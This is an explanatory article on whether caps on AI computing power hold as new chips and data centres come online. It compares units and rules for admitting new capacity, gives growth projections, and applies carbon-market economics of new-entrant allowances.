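# Do compute caps that make room for new capacity hold over time?

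## What a cap limits and how new capacity is let in

A compute cap is a legal or agreed upper limit on the computing power, or "compute", used to train, test or run AI systems. Governments have long capped carbon emissions, fish catches and oil output in much the same way. A regulator sets a total and divides it into allowances, each permitting its holder to use a stated amount. In the European Union's carbon market, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, one allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. The total shrinks every year, and companies buy about 57% of the allowances at auction and get the other 43% free.

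Every such scheme has to deal with new capacity, meaning plants, vessels, chips or data centres that start operating after the regulator sets the cap, including those owned by existing firms. In most industries, new capacity is a small part of the total in any one year. But Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the raw computing power of all AI chips sold to date multiplied by 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. About three-fifths of the total was therefore added during that year, so a cap drafted in mid-2025 with no rule for new capacity would have had no rule for most of the world's AI hardware a year later. The amount added is also growing. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 every year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling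 every 9 months*.

If new chips come with their own allowances, the total compute allowed can rise while the cap stays in force. Whether that happens depends on what the cap counts and how it admits new capacity.

### Hardware or operations

"Compute" can mean either the hardware or the number of operations it carries out (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). A cap can apply to either. A cap on a stock limits how much of something exists at a given moment, such as chips, megawatts of data-centre power or licensed fishing vessels. A cap on use limits what people do with it over a period, such as operations performed in a year, tonnes emitted or fish landed in a season. Use is roughly the stock multiplied by how fast it works and how long it runs.

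Under a stock cap, owners can run the same hardware for more hours or, if the cap counts pieces, swap old chips for better ones. Under a cap on use, they can build as much hardware as they like if they leave the excess idle, which makes the agreement easy to abandon later. A cap on use also requires the regulator to meter operations instead of counting machines.

A stock cap must also specify when a chip starts to count. Josh You, Somala and Edelman (2025) warn in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that their estimates for the chipmaker AMD cover chips produced and sold, which may not yet be running in a data centre. A cap that counts chips sold and a cap that counts chips in operation could differ by months of output.

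The effect of a cap also depends on who owns the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), while a large part of Google's compute never reaches its own AI laboratory because Google rents it out or needs it elsewhere. A cap on the compute that developers own would therefore barely affect OpenAI and Anthropic.

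### The units

The basic unit of compute use is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car travels and FLOP per second to its speed. Companies' internal records often use GPU-hours instead. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

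Stocks of compute are commonly measured in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI calculates them by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. 8-bit arithmetic is fast and imprecise, but accurate enough for AI work. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

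American export controls use another measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, a figure that *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario exercise on AI progress, uses for its conversions. Dividing by eight gives about 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 6 × 10²² in a year at full speed, though chips in actual use perform considerably fewer.

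A cap in megawatts appeals to regulators because power lines and cooling plant are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI figures reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power. That is roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent. The ratio falls as chips become more efficient, so a fixed megawatt cap permits more compute with each generation.

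Counting chips has the same weakness, and the effect can appear within a quarter. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the computing power in those shipments doubled.

Even H100-equivalents don't fully capture how much "agentic inference" chips can support, meaning the running of finished models on long tasks, because it depends on memory and on the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. Li also measured this capacity across the world's chips and found that it grew 4.6 times in the year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times, a gain of about 77% per H100-equivalent. One of Nvidia's newer chips, the GB300, counts for eight times an older H200 on this index, according to a Russian-language account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов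 выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). According to the same account, the GB300 delivered only about half of the calculated throughput in a test on a real model, Kimi K3. A unit that is closer to what people care about tends to depend on more modelling, and a legal limit has to survive disputes over that modelling.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A developer who halves the operations needed for a given result doubles their effective compute without buying more hardware. No meter can measure effective compute, and it can keep rising even while a cap on physical compute holds perfectly.

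### One training run, or everything

Most compute limits in law so far apply to a single model. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes, a general-purpose model counts as having high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Crossing this threshold brings extra duties but doesn't ban the model. Some draft treaties go further and ban any system above a threshold. Their term for this, "global compute cap", is confusing because the ban limits each system but not the total compute of all systems.

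The gap between those two ideas is large. On the peak figures above, 15 million H100-equivalents could perform about 9 × 10²⁹ operations in a year, enough for more than 90,000 training runs that each stop just short of 10²⁵. Real utilisation would lower that number, perhaps by more than half, but the gap would still be large. A per-model threshold also leaves out most of the computing done after training. Pistillo and colleagues note that, for systems with very many users, inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training.

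A per-model threshold therefore needs no rule for new data centres, since it stays at 10²⁵ operations however many are built. Its main problems are that better algorithms get more out of the same amount of compute, and that nobody has agreed on what to count. Pistillo and colleagues report that estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. New hardware affects the threshold only indirectly, by making large runs cheaper. Under a cap on total compute, somebody has to decide whether a new data centre's operations count against the existing total or are allowed on top of it.

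### Four ways to let newcomers in

Suppose a cap of 100 units, and a company that opens a data centre and needs 5.

The simplest solution is for the company to buy 5 units from existing holders. The total stays at 100, and the existing holders keep 95 units and receive payment for the other 5. A similar approach uses an offset ratio, the number of existing units that must be retired for each new one. A one-for-one ratio keeps the total constant, and a higher ratio reduces it.

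Alternatively, the regulator can create a set-aside by giving existing firms 95 units at the start and holding back 5 for newcomers. The EU's carbon market has a large set-aside, which began the 2013 to 2020 trading period with 480.2 million allowances for new installations and existing ones that expanded, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes status update for New Entrants' Reserve* (2017). By January 2017, about halfway through the period, the Commission had committed 114.1 million of them to 527 installations, less than a quarter of the reserve. Reserves can also run out. Under *Part 4A Free Allocation* of the UK scheme's rules, newcomers draw on the reserve in date order until nothing is left.

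Or the regulator can issue 5 new units on top of the 100. These are additive allowances, and the total is now 105.

A newcomer that applies receives 5 units under either a set-aside or an additive allowance. Existing firms give up those 5 units under a set-aside but nothing under an additive allowance, so the additive version is much easier to agree on. A law that provides "allowances for new entrants" could be using either one, so one has to check whether the units come from inside or outside the cap. A set-aside can also become additive later, if the regulator refills an empty reserve from outside the cap.

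The last method is a share cap, which limits some use of compute to a percentage of total capacity rather than a fixed amount. If the limit is 20% and capacity is 500, the permitted amount is 100. When new data centres bring capacity to 525, it rises to 105 without a regulator having to issue anything. Several recent proposals for AI take this form. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) discusses a 15% limit on the compute a company devotes to making its models more capable. Minimum shares for other uses have the same effect. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results, which leaves at most 5% for everything else.

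| Rule | Total permitted at the start | After one newcomer | After a second | Who gives up units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase from holders | 100 | 100 | 100 | Existing holders, for payment |
| Set-aside of 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 (reserve empty; the second must buy) | Existing holders, in advance |
| Additive allowances | 100 | 105 | 110 | Nobody |
| Share cap of 20%, each newcomer adding 25 units of capacity | 100 | 105 | 110 | Nobody |

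Under a share cap, the amount a company may use depends on what counts towards the total. Larsen and Dean list new racks that aren't yet in use as idle compute. If idle compute counts towards the total, new chips raise the company's limit even before anyone switches them on.

### Erosion, and the word "ratchet"

A cap erodes when the total it permits rises above what its makers announced when they adopted it. If a government announced a cap of 100 units for each of three years and allowances for newcomers raised the total to 110, the cap has eroded by 10 units. A rising total doesn't by itself show that a cap has failed, because the rise may have been planned. A government could publish caps of 100, 105 and 110 units for the first three years at the outset and keep to them.

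By the same reasoning, a cap can weaken even as it falls. Current law lowers the EU's carbon cap by 4.3% a year, rising to 4.4% from 2028, which would bring it to zero around 2039 or 2040. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the decline to 3.7% for 2031–2035 and 1.7% for 2036–2040, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. If that becomes law, the cap will still shrink each year but will permit more emissions than current law allows. The extra room comes from international credits and the permanent removal of carbon from the air, according to the Commission, rather than from an allowance for new plants.

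In a harder, intermediate case, a law might state a total of 100 but also openly give every new site its own allowance, so that the rule for growth is announced but the resulting total is not. A sensible test is whether someone with only the adopted text could have worked out the total for a given later year. They could do this from a published schedule, but with additive allowances they would have to guess how much other people would build, so it seems fair to treat growth past the stated 100 as erosion. The test is harder to apply to a share cap, which never states a total and can stay at its announced 15% while the permitted amount grows.

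Writers on caps often call this kind of drift a "ratchet", a word with two opposite meanings. In the economics of planning, it means that when a factory beats its target, the planner sets a higher one the next year, so the manager learns not to do too well. In the other usage, a ratchet is a limit that rises under pressure, such as a shortage or a building boom, and doesn't come back down when the pressure passes. Both could happen to a compute cap. A developer that used less than its allowance might lose the difference the next year, and so have reason to use all of it, while the total allowed rose with each wave of new data centres.

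### Three yardsticks that can disagree

People who ask whether a cap is holding may be referring to the absolute total it permits, that total as a share of all capacity, or the reduction compared with what would have happened without a cap.

In the earlier example, the cap is 100 and capacity is 500. Assume also that companies would put 60% of capacity to the restricted use if there were no cap. A year later, capacity has grown 2.6 times, to 1,300, and additive allowances have raised the permitted total by half, to 150. But the permitted share of capacity has fallen from 20% to under 12%, and the reduction compared with having no cap has grown from 67% (100 instead of 300) to 81% (150 instead of 780). Critics can therefore correctly report that the cap lets through 50% more restricted use, even though it is stricter than ever by the other two measures, which its defenders can cite.

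The right measure depends on the reason for the cap. If the danger begins once there is enough compute to build a certain kind of system, only the absolute total matters, even if it is a shrinking share of a growing fleet. If the aim is to gain time, the natural measure is a comparison with an uncapped world. Larsen and Dean use this comparison when they roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

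The comparison is also by far the easiest of the three to get wrong. Inspectors can count chips and, with more difficulty, operations, but they can't inspect the data centres that companies would have built without the cap. That capacity has to be estimated, and a higher estimate makes any cap look better.

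## Calculation: how fast the total rises under each rule

K is installed capacity, and C is the cap, meaning the amount of restricted use that the law permits. Both are measured in the same unit. K₀ and C₀ are their values on the day the cap takes effect.

- Fixed total: C = C₀
- Additive allowance: C = C₀ + a(K − K₀), where a is the fraction of each addition that comes with permission
- Share cap: C = sK, where s is the permitted share

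The first formula covers both purchases from existing holders and set-asides.

The other two rules are the same if a equals the cap's starting share of capacity, C₀/K₀, because the additive formula then simplifies to C = aK, which is a share cap. For example, a regulator that starts with a cap at 20% of capacity and gives every new data centre an allowance for 20% of its chips has in effect written a share cap. With a smaller a, the cap's share of capacity falls towards a but never goes below it. With a larger a, the share rises.

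The cap also depends on whether the law subtracts scrapped chips when it calculates K − K₀. If a law grants an allowance for every new chip and lets owners keep the old allowance when they scrap a chip, C rises even if capacity stays the same. If the allowance is 5% of new capacity, a fleet of 100 units that replaces a fifth of its chips each year gains 1 unit of permission a year, which raises a cap of 20 to 25 after five years.

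If capacity starts at K₀ and multiplies by g every year, it reaches K = K₀gᵗ after t years. The results below are projections from assumed growth rates, not observations of any cap. They also assume that companies build as much with the cap as without it, which is doubtful for economic reasons discussed later.

### Which growth rate to use

Epoch AI puts growth in the computing power of chips sold at 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Growth shows some signs of slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

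That is a growth rate for sales, and K is a stock. The stock's growth rate matches that of sales once sales have grown steadily for a few years, but the two can differ a lot after a change of pace. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock tripled in 2025 while additions grew 2.7 times. The stock grew faster because the older stock was still small compared with new sales after the 2023 surge.

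The gap between stock growth and sales growth should close quickly. If a stock rose from 1 to 3 in 2025, sales that year were 2. If sales then grow 2.5 times a year, they will be 5 in 2026 and 12.5 in 2027, and the stock will reach 8 and then 20.5. The stock grows 2.67 times in the first year and 2.56 times in the second, so the sales growth rate of 2.5 is a reasonable but slightly low estimate of stock growth. It would be a very poor estimate if sales stalled, because with sales constant at 2 a year, the stock would still grow by two-thirds in the first year and 40% in the second.

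Retirements have only a small effect on K. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract scrapped chips, because the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock. At growth of 2.5 times a year, those shipments make up 84% of it. If every older chip were retired, K would be only 16% smaller and would still grow at the same rate.

The delay between delivery and operation matters more, though mainly for the level of K. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. A share cap of 15% would have permitted 3 million if it counted all chips sold, 2.4 million if it counted chips running after a one-quarter delay, and 1.8 million after a two-quarter delay. The delay changes the growth rate only if its length changes, and a shrinking delay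 raises it. The cloud company CoreWeave, for example, cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025.

The growth rate could be lower or higher than 2.5 times a year. AI 2027 forecast that the world's stock of compute would grow 2.25 times a year to the end of 2027, and Epoch AI found growth of about 2.3 times a year since 2019 for Nvidia's chips alone. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was higher, with total capacity growing about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

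Growth could also be much slower, because the current rate depends on rising spending. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing about 70% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar spent on chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Multiplying the two growth factors, 1.7 and 1.49, gives about 2.5 times a year. If spending stopped growing, the compute stock's growth would eventually fall to about 1.5 times a year, the rate from better performance per dollar alone. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1% of world output, so it can't grow at 70% a year for very long unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

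### A 5% allowance on new capacity

The calculation starts with 100 units of compute installed and 20 permitted, and the cap rises by 5% of any capacity added. If installed capacity multiplies by 2.5 each year, it reaches about 1,563 units after three years, and the cap rises to about 93. For comparison, a fixed total would stay at 20, and a cap set at 20% of installed capacity would rise to about 313.

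| Year | Installed capacity | Fixed total (share of capacity) | Additive allowance of 5% (share of capacity) | Share cap of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 20 |
| 1 | 250 | 20 (8%) | 27.5 (11%) | 50 |
| 2 | 625 | 20 (3.2%) | 46.3 (7.4%) | 125 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 20 (1.3%) | 93.1 (6.0%) | 313 |

The cap has more than quadrupled while its share of capacity has fallen from 20% to 6%.

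The cap gains 7.5 units in its first year and almost 47 in its third. Its yearly growth rises from 38% to 68% to 101%, and keeps climbing towards 150% (the full 2.5 times) because the original 20 units make up a shrinking share of the total. Reviewers looking at the rule after twelve months would see a modest rise and could easily conclude that the allowance was harmless.

A smaller allowance helps, but not as much as the percentage suggests. At 1% instead of 5%, the cap would still rise by nearly three-quarters in three years, to about 35, because the 1% applies to additions more than fourteen times as large as everything installed at the start.

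For a cap on use, the amount of use over the whole period may matter more than the rate at the end. Over the three years, the 5% rule permits about 125 unit-years of restricted use, where a unit-year is one unit running for a year. The fixed total permits 60. The 5% rule therefore permits roughly twice as much use over the period, although the rate it permits at the end is 4.7 times higher.

### A cut from 64% to 15%

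A share cap can begin with a steep cut. Suppose a restricted use takes 64% of capacity and a law caps it at 15%, as in the Larsen and Dean proposal. With 100 units installed, the use drops from 64 units to 15.

The permitted amount returns to its level before the law, 64 units, when capacity has grown by a factor of 64/15, or about 4.3. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, that takes about 19 months. After three years, the permitted amount is 234 units, more than three times the level before the law.

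But without the law it would have been 1,000, if companies had kept giving the use 64% of their capacity. As long as the share cap holds, the uncapped amount stays 4.3 times the capped one, whatever the growth rate. A share cap therefore works as a delay. At any moment, companies have as much compute for the restricted use as they would have had 19 months earlier without a cap. That delay stays at 19 months, while under a fixed total it gets longer every day.

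In general, the delay in years is ln(u/s)/ln(g), where u is the uncapped share and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, tightening the cap adds relatively little delay. Going from 15% to 5% cuts the permitted compute by another factor of three but adds only about 14 months, for a total of 33.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. A 64% share of the earlier total is about 256,000, nearly the same as a 15% share of the later one, about 255,000. Whatever share OpenAI actually gave to any one use, a cut in that proportion would have set the use back by one year, not 19 months, because OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year.

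This matters if the cap applies to each company's own capacity. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the annual growth in compute spending at 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, and their compute may well be growing faster, since each dollar buys more over time. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two biggest developers quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, which doubles their share of the total in about two and a half years. If the cap were a fixed share of each company's own capacity, the compute permitted to those two would also quadruple each year. A projection from the global growth rate would miss part of that rise, at the companies the cap is most likely meant to limit.

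### Faster and slower growth

Both examples depend heavily on g.

| Yearly growth in capacity | 5% additive rule: cap after 3 years (from 20) | Its share of capacity | Share cut from 64% to 15%: months to regain the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (spending on chips stays flat) | 32 | 9.4% | 43 |
| 2.25 times (AI 2027 forecast) | 72 | 6.3% | 21 |
| 2.5 times (Epoch AI, sales since 2024) | 93 | 6.0% | 19 |
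| 3.3 times (Epoch AI, earlier estimate) | 195 | 5.4% | 15 |

Faster building makes the additive cap larger in units but smaller as a share. Across the last three rows, the cap nearly triples while the share barely changes. Promising a particular total under an additive rule therefore requires forecasting construction.

A cap could itself help bring about the growth rate in the slow row. If companies expected to use only a small part of their new chips for what they most wanted, they might order fewer. The 15% share cap would then hold restricted use below its starting level for more than three and a half years. But most of the new chips could still earn money doing unrestricted work, so it isn't obvious that orders would fall much.

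### Better chips under a fixed cap

A fixed total in megawatts or chip numbers loosens as chips improve, even if newcomers get no allowances.

Performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. At that rate, the same number of chips provides 4.1 times as much compute after three years, which is almost as much loosening as the 5% additive rule produced. A cap on the number of chips that admits no newcomers could therefore become nearly as loose as a cap in H100-equivalents that admits them.

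The figure of 1.6 may be too high for the coming years. Part of the past gain came from arithmetic with fewer bits, since halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. AI work has already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to go lower. AI 2027 assumed that chip efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, or about 2.5 over three years.

Energy efficiency improves more slowly. Epoch AI describes the gain as roughly 40% a year and also as a doubling every 2.7 years, but a 2.7-year doubling is only about 29% a year. At these rates, a fixed number of megawatts would support between 2.2 and 2.7 times as much compute after three years.

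Compute per megawatt varies by at least that much between existing sites. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* for November 2026, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, which uses Google's TPU v7 chips, has about 1,400. A 100-megawatt allowance would therefore permit 48,000 H100-equivalents at the first site and 140,000 at the second. If a company with an efficient site bought megawatts from the owner of an inefficient one, it would raise the world's permitted compute without breaking any rule.

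These factors assume that owners replace their chips straight away, but they don't. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. Slow replacement delays the loosening but doesn't lower its eventual rate, because a fleet that turns over every four years still improves as fast as new chips do, a couple of years behind them. A binding cap would make each megawatt or chip slot more valuable, which would give owners a reason to replace hardware sooner.

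The gains also vary from year to year. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. A regulator who set a cap in early 2023 and estimated its drift from the first year's data would have greatly underestimated the drift in the third year.

Counting H100-equivalents removes most of this problem, though not the part that comes from better memory and faster links between chips.

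### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Better algorithms weaken a cap whatever unit it is set in. If they multiply the results from each operation by m every year, effective compute under a fixed physical cap grows by a factor of mᵗ over t years. With a cap fixed at 20 units, those 20 units would produce as much after three years as 68 units did at the start if m is 1.5, 160 if m is 2, and 540 if m is 3.

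These values of m are assumptions. The rate is much harder to measure than the speed of a chip, which is listed on a specification sheet. There is less doubt about the direction. In its analysis of a possible compute shortage, Epoch AI judges that training and inference efficiency are improving fast enough for smaller, cheaper models to quickly match today's frontier.

Algorithmic gains multiply whatever growth in compute the rule for newcomers allows. If m is 2, effective compute under the 5% additive rule grows by a factor of about 37 over three years (4.7 from new allowances times 8 from algorithms). Growth in effective compute would undo the cut in share from 64% to 15% in under 11 months instead of 19.

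An important objection is that algorithmic progress itself depends on experiments that use compute, so a cap that covered those experiments would slow it. Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, supports this, since final training runs took only a small share of what each company spent on compute for research and development. Frontier companies have many plausible research directions and must spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work.

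How much this helps depends on how strongly algorithmic progress responds to compute. Assume that algorithms would double the value of each operation every year without a cap, and that the 15% share cap leaves 4.3 times less compute for experiments. If progress doesn't depend on that compute, algorithms still multiply the value of each operation by 8 over three years. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute for experiments, the factor is 2.7. If it is directly proportional to that compute, the factor is 1.6.

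The objection is stronger for a fixed total. If compute would grow 2.5-fold a year without a cap, companies under a fixed total fall further behind that level each year, and their algorithms improve ever more slowly. If progress responds in full proportion and the cap starts at current use, the algorithmic gain never rises much above a factor of 2, however long the cap lasts.

It seems too optimistic, though, to assume that progress would fall in full proportion to the number of experiments. Companies short of compute would drop their least promising experiments first, and some progress needs little compute. AI Futures Project expects people to keep making inference more efficient even during a complete pause, in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. A cap in one country also wouldn't stop researchers elsewhere from publishing methods that its companies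 could adopt.

Even full proportion would do little to slow growth under a share cap. Physical compute under the 15% limit would still grow by a factor of 15.6 in three years. With the remaining factor of 1.6 from algorithms, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 25.

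## Economic theory: how allowances for newcomers change what firms and regulators do

If a compute cap gives new data centres valuable allowances, companies have a reason to build more than they otherwise would. Once the data centres are built, the regulator has a reason to be generous with allowances. Economists worked out most of this theory for carbon markets, starting from a result that seems to remove the worry.

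### Why it shouldn't matter who gets the allowances

Under a fixed cap with tradable allowances, the initial split affects how rich each company is but not how much any company uses. This result comes from Montgomery's *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972). Hahn and Stavins call it the independence property in *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians*. A scheme has this property if trading meets the cap at the lowest cost and produces the same outcome however the regulator first distributes the allowances.

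The reason is opportunity cost. Suppose an allowance sells for $4 million. A company that received one free and uses it gives up the $4 million it could have earned by selling it. A company without one has to pay $4 million. Both will therefore use an allowance only for work that is worth more than $4 million to them. In symbols:

profit = revenue − costs − v(E − A)

Here v is the price of an allowance, E is the number of units the company uses, and A is the number of allowances it received free. Using one more unit costs the company v regardless of A, so A affects its wealth but not its decisions.

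If the property holds, the same companies will use the same amounts under a cap of 100 units whether the regulator gives all the units to existing firms, reserves 5 for newcomers or auctions them all. Politicians could then hand out allowances to win support without weakening the cap, which explains the title Hahn and Stavins chose.

The property holds only if the total is fixed, trading is cheap, companies try to maximise profit, and no company is large enough to move the allowance price. Hahn and Stavins name market power as an obvious way for the property to fail. Market power would be a serious problem for compute, because a few companies would probably hold most of the allowances, and one of them might keep spare allowances to stop a rival from growing.

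The number of free allowances a company gets also can't depend on what the company does. Allowances for new plants break this condition because a company receives them only if it builds. If they are added on top of the cap, they also break the condition that the total stays fixed.

### Free allowances as a subsidy to build

A hypothetical company is considering a data centre that would earn $135 million a year. It would cost $30 million a year to run and $100 million a year to pay off, leaving a profit of $5 million before allowances. The data centre would also need 5 allowances at $4 million each.

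| Rule | Profit if the company builds | Profit if it doesn't | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must buy 5 allowances | −$15 million | 0 | No |
| It receives 5 free, whether or not it builds | $5 million | $20 million (from selling them) | No |
| It receives 5 free only if it builds | $5 million | 0 | Yes |

The data centre makes the same profit in the last two rows. The company builds only in the last one because only there would it lose the allowances by not building. It would also have built without a cap, for the same $5 million. A newcomer that receives exactly the allowances it needs therefore faces the same investment decision as it would without a cap.

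The company doesn't even have to do the restricted work. Suppose the data centre could earn $115 million a year from unrestricted work alone. It would normally lose $15 million a year, but if it came with 5 free allowances, the company could sell them for $20 million and make a profit.

Ellerman's *New Entrant and Closure Provisions* (2006) sets out the general version of this argument for the EU's carbon market. American schemes had generally made new plants buy allowances and let closed plants keep theirs. In Europe, all 25 member states set allowances aside for newcomers, and most took them away from plants that closed. In Ellerman's model, the yearly cost of adding a unit of capacity falls from z to z − ve, where z is the yearly capital charge, v is the value of an allowance, and e is the number of allowances that come with the unit.

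Ellerman also points out that a new plant with free allowances has as much reason as any other plant to cut emissions, because it can sell any allowance it doesn't use. The direct effect of the free allowances is that companies build more plants.

The subsidy can be large. Denmark's allocation plan gave a new power plant 1,710 allowances a year for each megawatt of capacity, based on an efficient gas plant running 5,000 hours a year. At €20 per allowance, these were worth €34,200 a year. Ellerman assumes that a gas plant costs about €600,000 per megawatt and that owners need 15% of this each year for interest and depreciation. He calculates this yearly charge as €75,000 and concludes that the allowances cover almost half of it. However, 15% of €600,000 is €90,000, so the allowances cover 38%. *New Entrant Allocation in the Nordic Energy Sectors* compared what two hypothetical energy plants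 would receive in different EU countries and found that a year's allocation was worth about as much as the fixed investment costs of a new installation.

Allowances for new data centres may or may not be worth as much, because their price is unknown. Under a rule that gives new capacity allowances for 5% of its chips, the subsidy would match Denmark's 38% only if permission to use a chip for restricted work cost 7.6 times as much per year as the chip. The price could get that high if companies think the restricted work will decide who leads the industry. If every new chip came with permission for its full use, the price would need to be only 0.38 times the chip's yearly cost.

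An additive rule creates a feedback loop, because the subsidy raises construction and construction raises the cap. If the subsidy covered 38% of the cost of capacity and companies kept their own spending the same, they could build about 1.6 times as much, and the cap would rise 1.6 times as fast. A calculation that assumes the subsidy doesn't affect construction would leave this out. But each additive allowance also makes all allowances a little less scarce, which lowers their price and shrinks the subsidy. A set-aside doesn't lower the price in this way, but its reserve can run out.

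Even when the total holds, Ellerman expects the extra building to have different effects in electricity and in other industries. People use about the same amount of electricity in the short run whatever it costs, so extra power plants mostly displace older ones and lower the price of standby capacity. They could raise or lower the demand for allowances, since newer plants tend to be cleaner. In other industries, extra European plants take business from producers outside the scheme, which raises the demand for allowances and their price.

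AI looks more like the second case, because customers seem to keep finding uses for more compute. Subsidised data centres would then compete for the same fixed number of allowances and raise the price for all companies, including those that received no subsidy. Ellerman leaves open whether companies would anticipate the resulting glut and build less.

### Old plants that stay open for their allowances

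If closing a plant means losing its allowances, its owner has a reason to keep it open. Suppose a plant receives 100 allowances a year, but its output has fallen and it now uses only 60. The owner can sell the other 40 every year, but only while the plant stays open. Ellerman shows that a closure rule can therefore keep some plants open that would have closed without a carbon price. Verde, in *Installation entries and exits in the EU ETS*, reports that closures were concentrated in 2007 and 2012, the final years of two trading periods, and that closure rules most likely delayed them.

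This creates a dilemma for a cap on chips. If owners keep the allowances of scrapped chips, replacements raise the total, as in the earlier calculation. If they lose the allowances, they have a reason to leave obsolete chips plugged in, which wastes electricity and gives inspectors more to count.

As a compromise, some European countries let the owner of a closed plant transfer its allowances to a new one. In Germany, the new plant had to start within 18 months before or after the old one closed. According to Ellerman, such rules reduce the problem but don't remove it. The new plant would have received some free allowances anyway, so an owner who closes the old plant still gives up that many allowances. For chips, a transfer rule would at least stop a replacement chip from creating a second allowance.

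### When this year's use determines next year's allowance

Many schemes periodically recalculate free allowances using recent emissions or production as the new baseline, which economists call updating. European governments found it hard to avoid because they negotiated the overall budget one period at a time. Neuhoff, Keats Martínez and Sato (2006), in *Allocation, incentives and distortions*, warn that power companies will change what they do now if they expect it to affect how many allowances they receive later.

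Suppose each unit a company uses this year earns it β free allowances next year, the allowance price stays at v, and the interest rate is i. Using one more unit costs the company v now but earns it allowances worth βv/(1 + i) in today's money, so the net cost is v[1 − β/(1 + i)].

At an interest rate of 5%, the net cost of using a unit is about half the allowance price if β is 0.5, and a seventh if β is 0.9. Companies will cut their use only if doing so costs less than this net amount, so updating gives them less reason to cut at any given allowance price.

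Updating can't weaken a cap if the total is fixed. It makes everyone want to use more, so the allowance price rises until total use fits under the cap. Rosendahl (2008) studies this effect in *Incentives and prices in an emissions trading scheme with updating*. In the discussion-paper version, *Incentives and quota prices in an emission trading scheme with updating*, the allowance price always exceeds the cost of the last cut companies make. In its simulations, the price is probably several times that cost, unless the regulator auctions a large share of the allowances or distributes them in fixed amounts.

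Whether the outcome is still the cheapest one depends on whether the regulator bases later allowances on past emissions or past output. Lange and Böhringer (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, analyse a scheme with two periods. If the scheme is closed, so that its allowance price depends only on its own members, the regulator can use past emissions without raising total costs, because every company gets the same discount on emitting and a higher allowance price cancels it. Using past output would raise total costs, because companies would have a reason to produce more than their customers wanted at full cost, and no change in the allowance price would cancel that incentive evenly across companies.

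A small scheme linked to a larger market can't rely on a higher allowance price, because the larger market sets the price. In such a scheme, the ideal allocation doesn't depend on anything a company did in the first period. The same would apply to a national compute cap if companies could buy allowances abroad.

Updating doesn't necessarily favour newcomers either. Rosendahl and Storrøsten, in *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, compared updating with a one-time allocation based on emissions before the scheme began, and found that both give firms the same incentives to enter or leave the market. Under updating, a newcomer pays a higher price at first and receives free allowances later, and the two effects cancel out. Updating therefore doesn't encourage expansion overall in a closed scheme with a fixed total and allowances based on past emissions.

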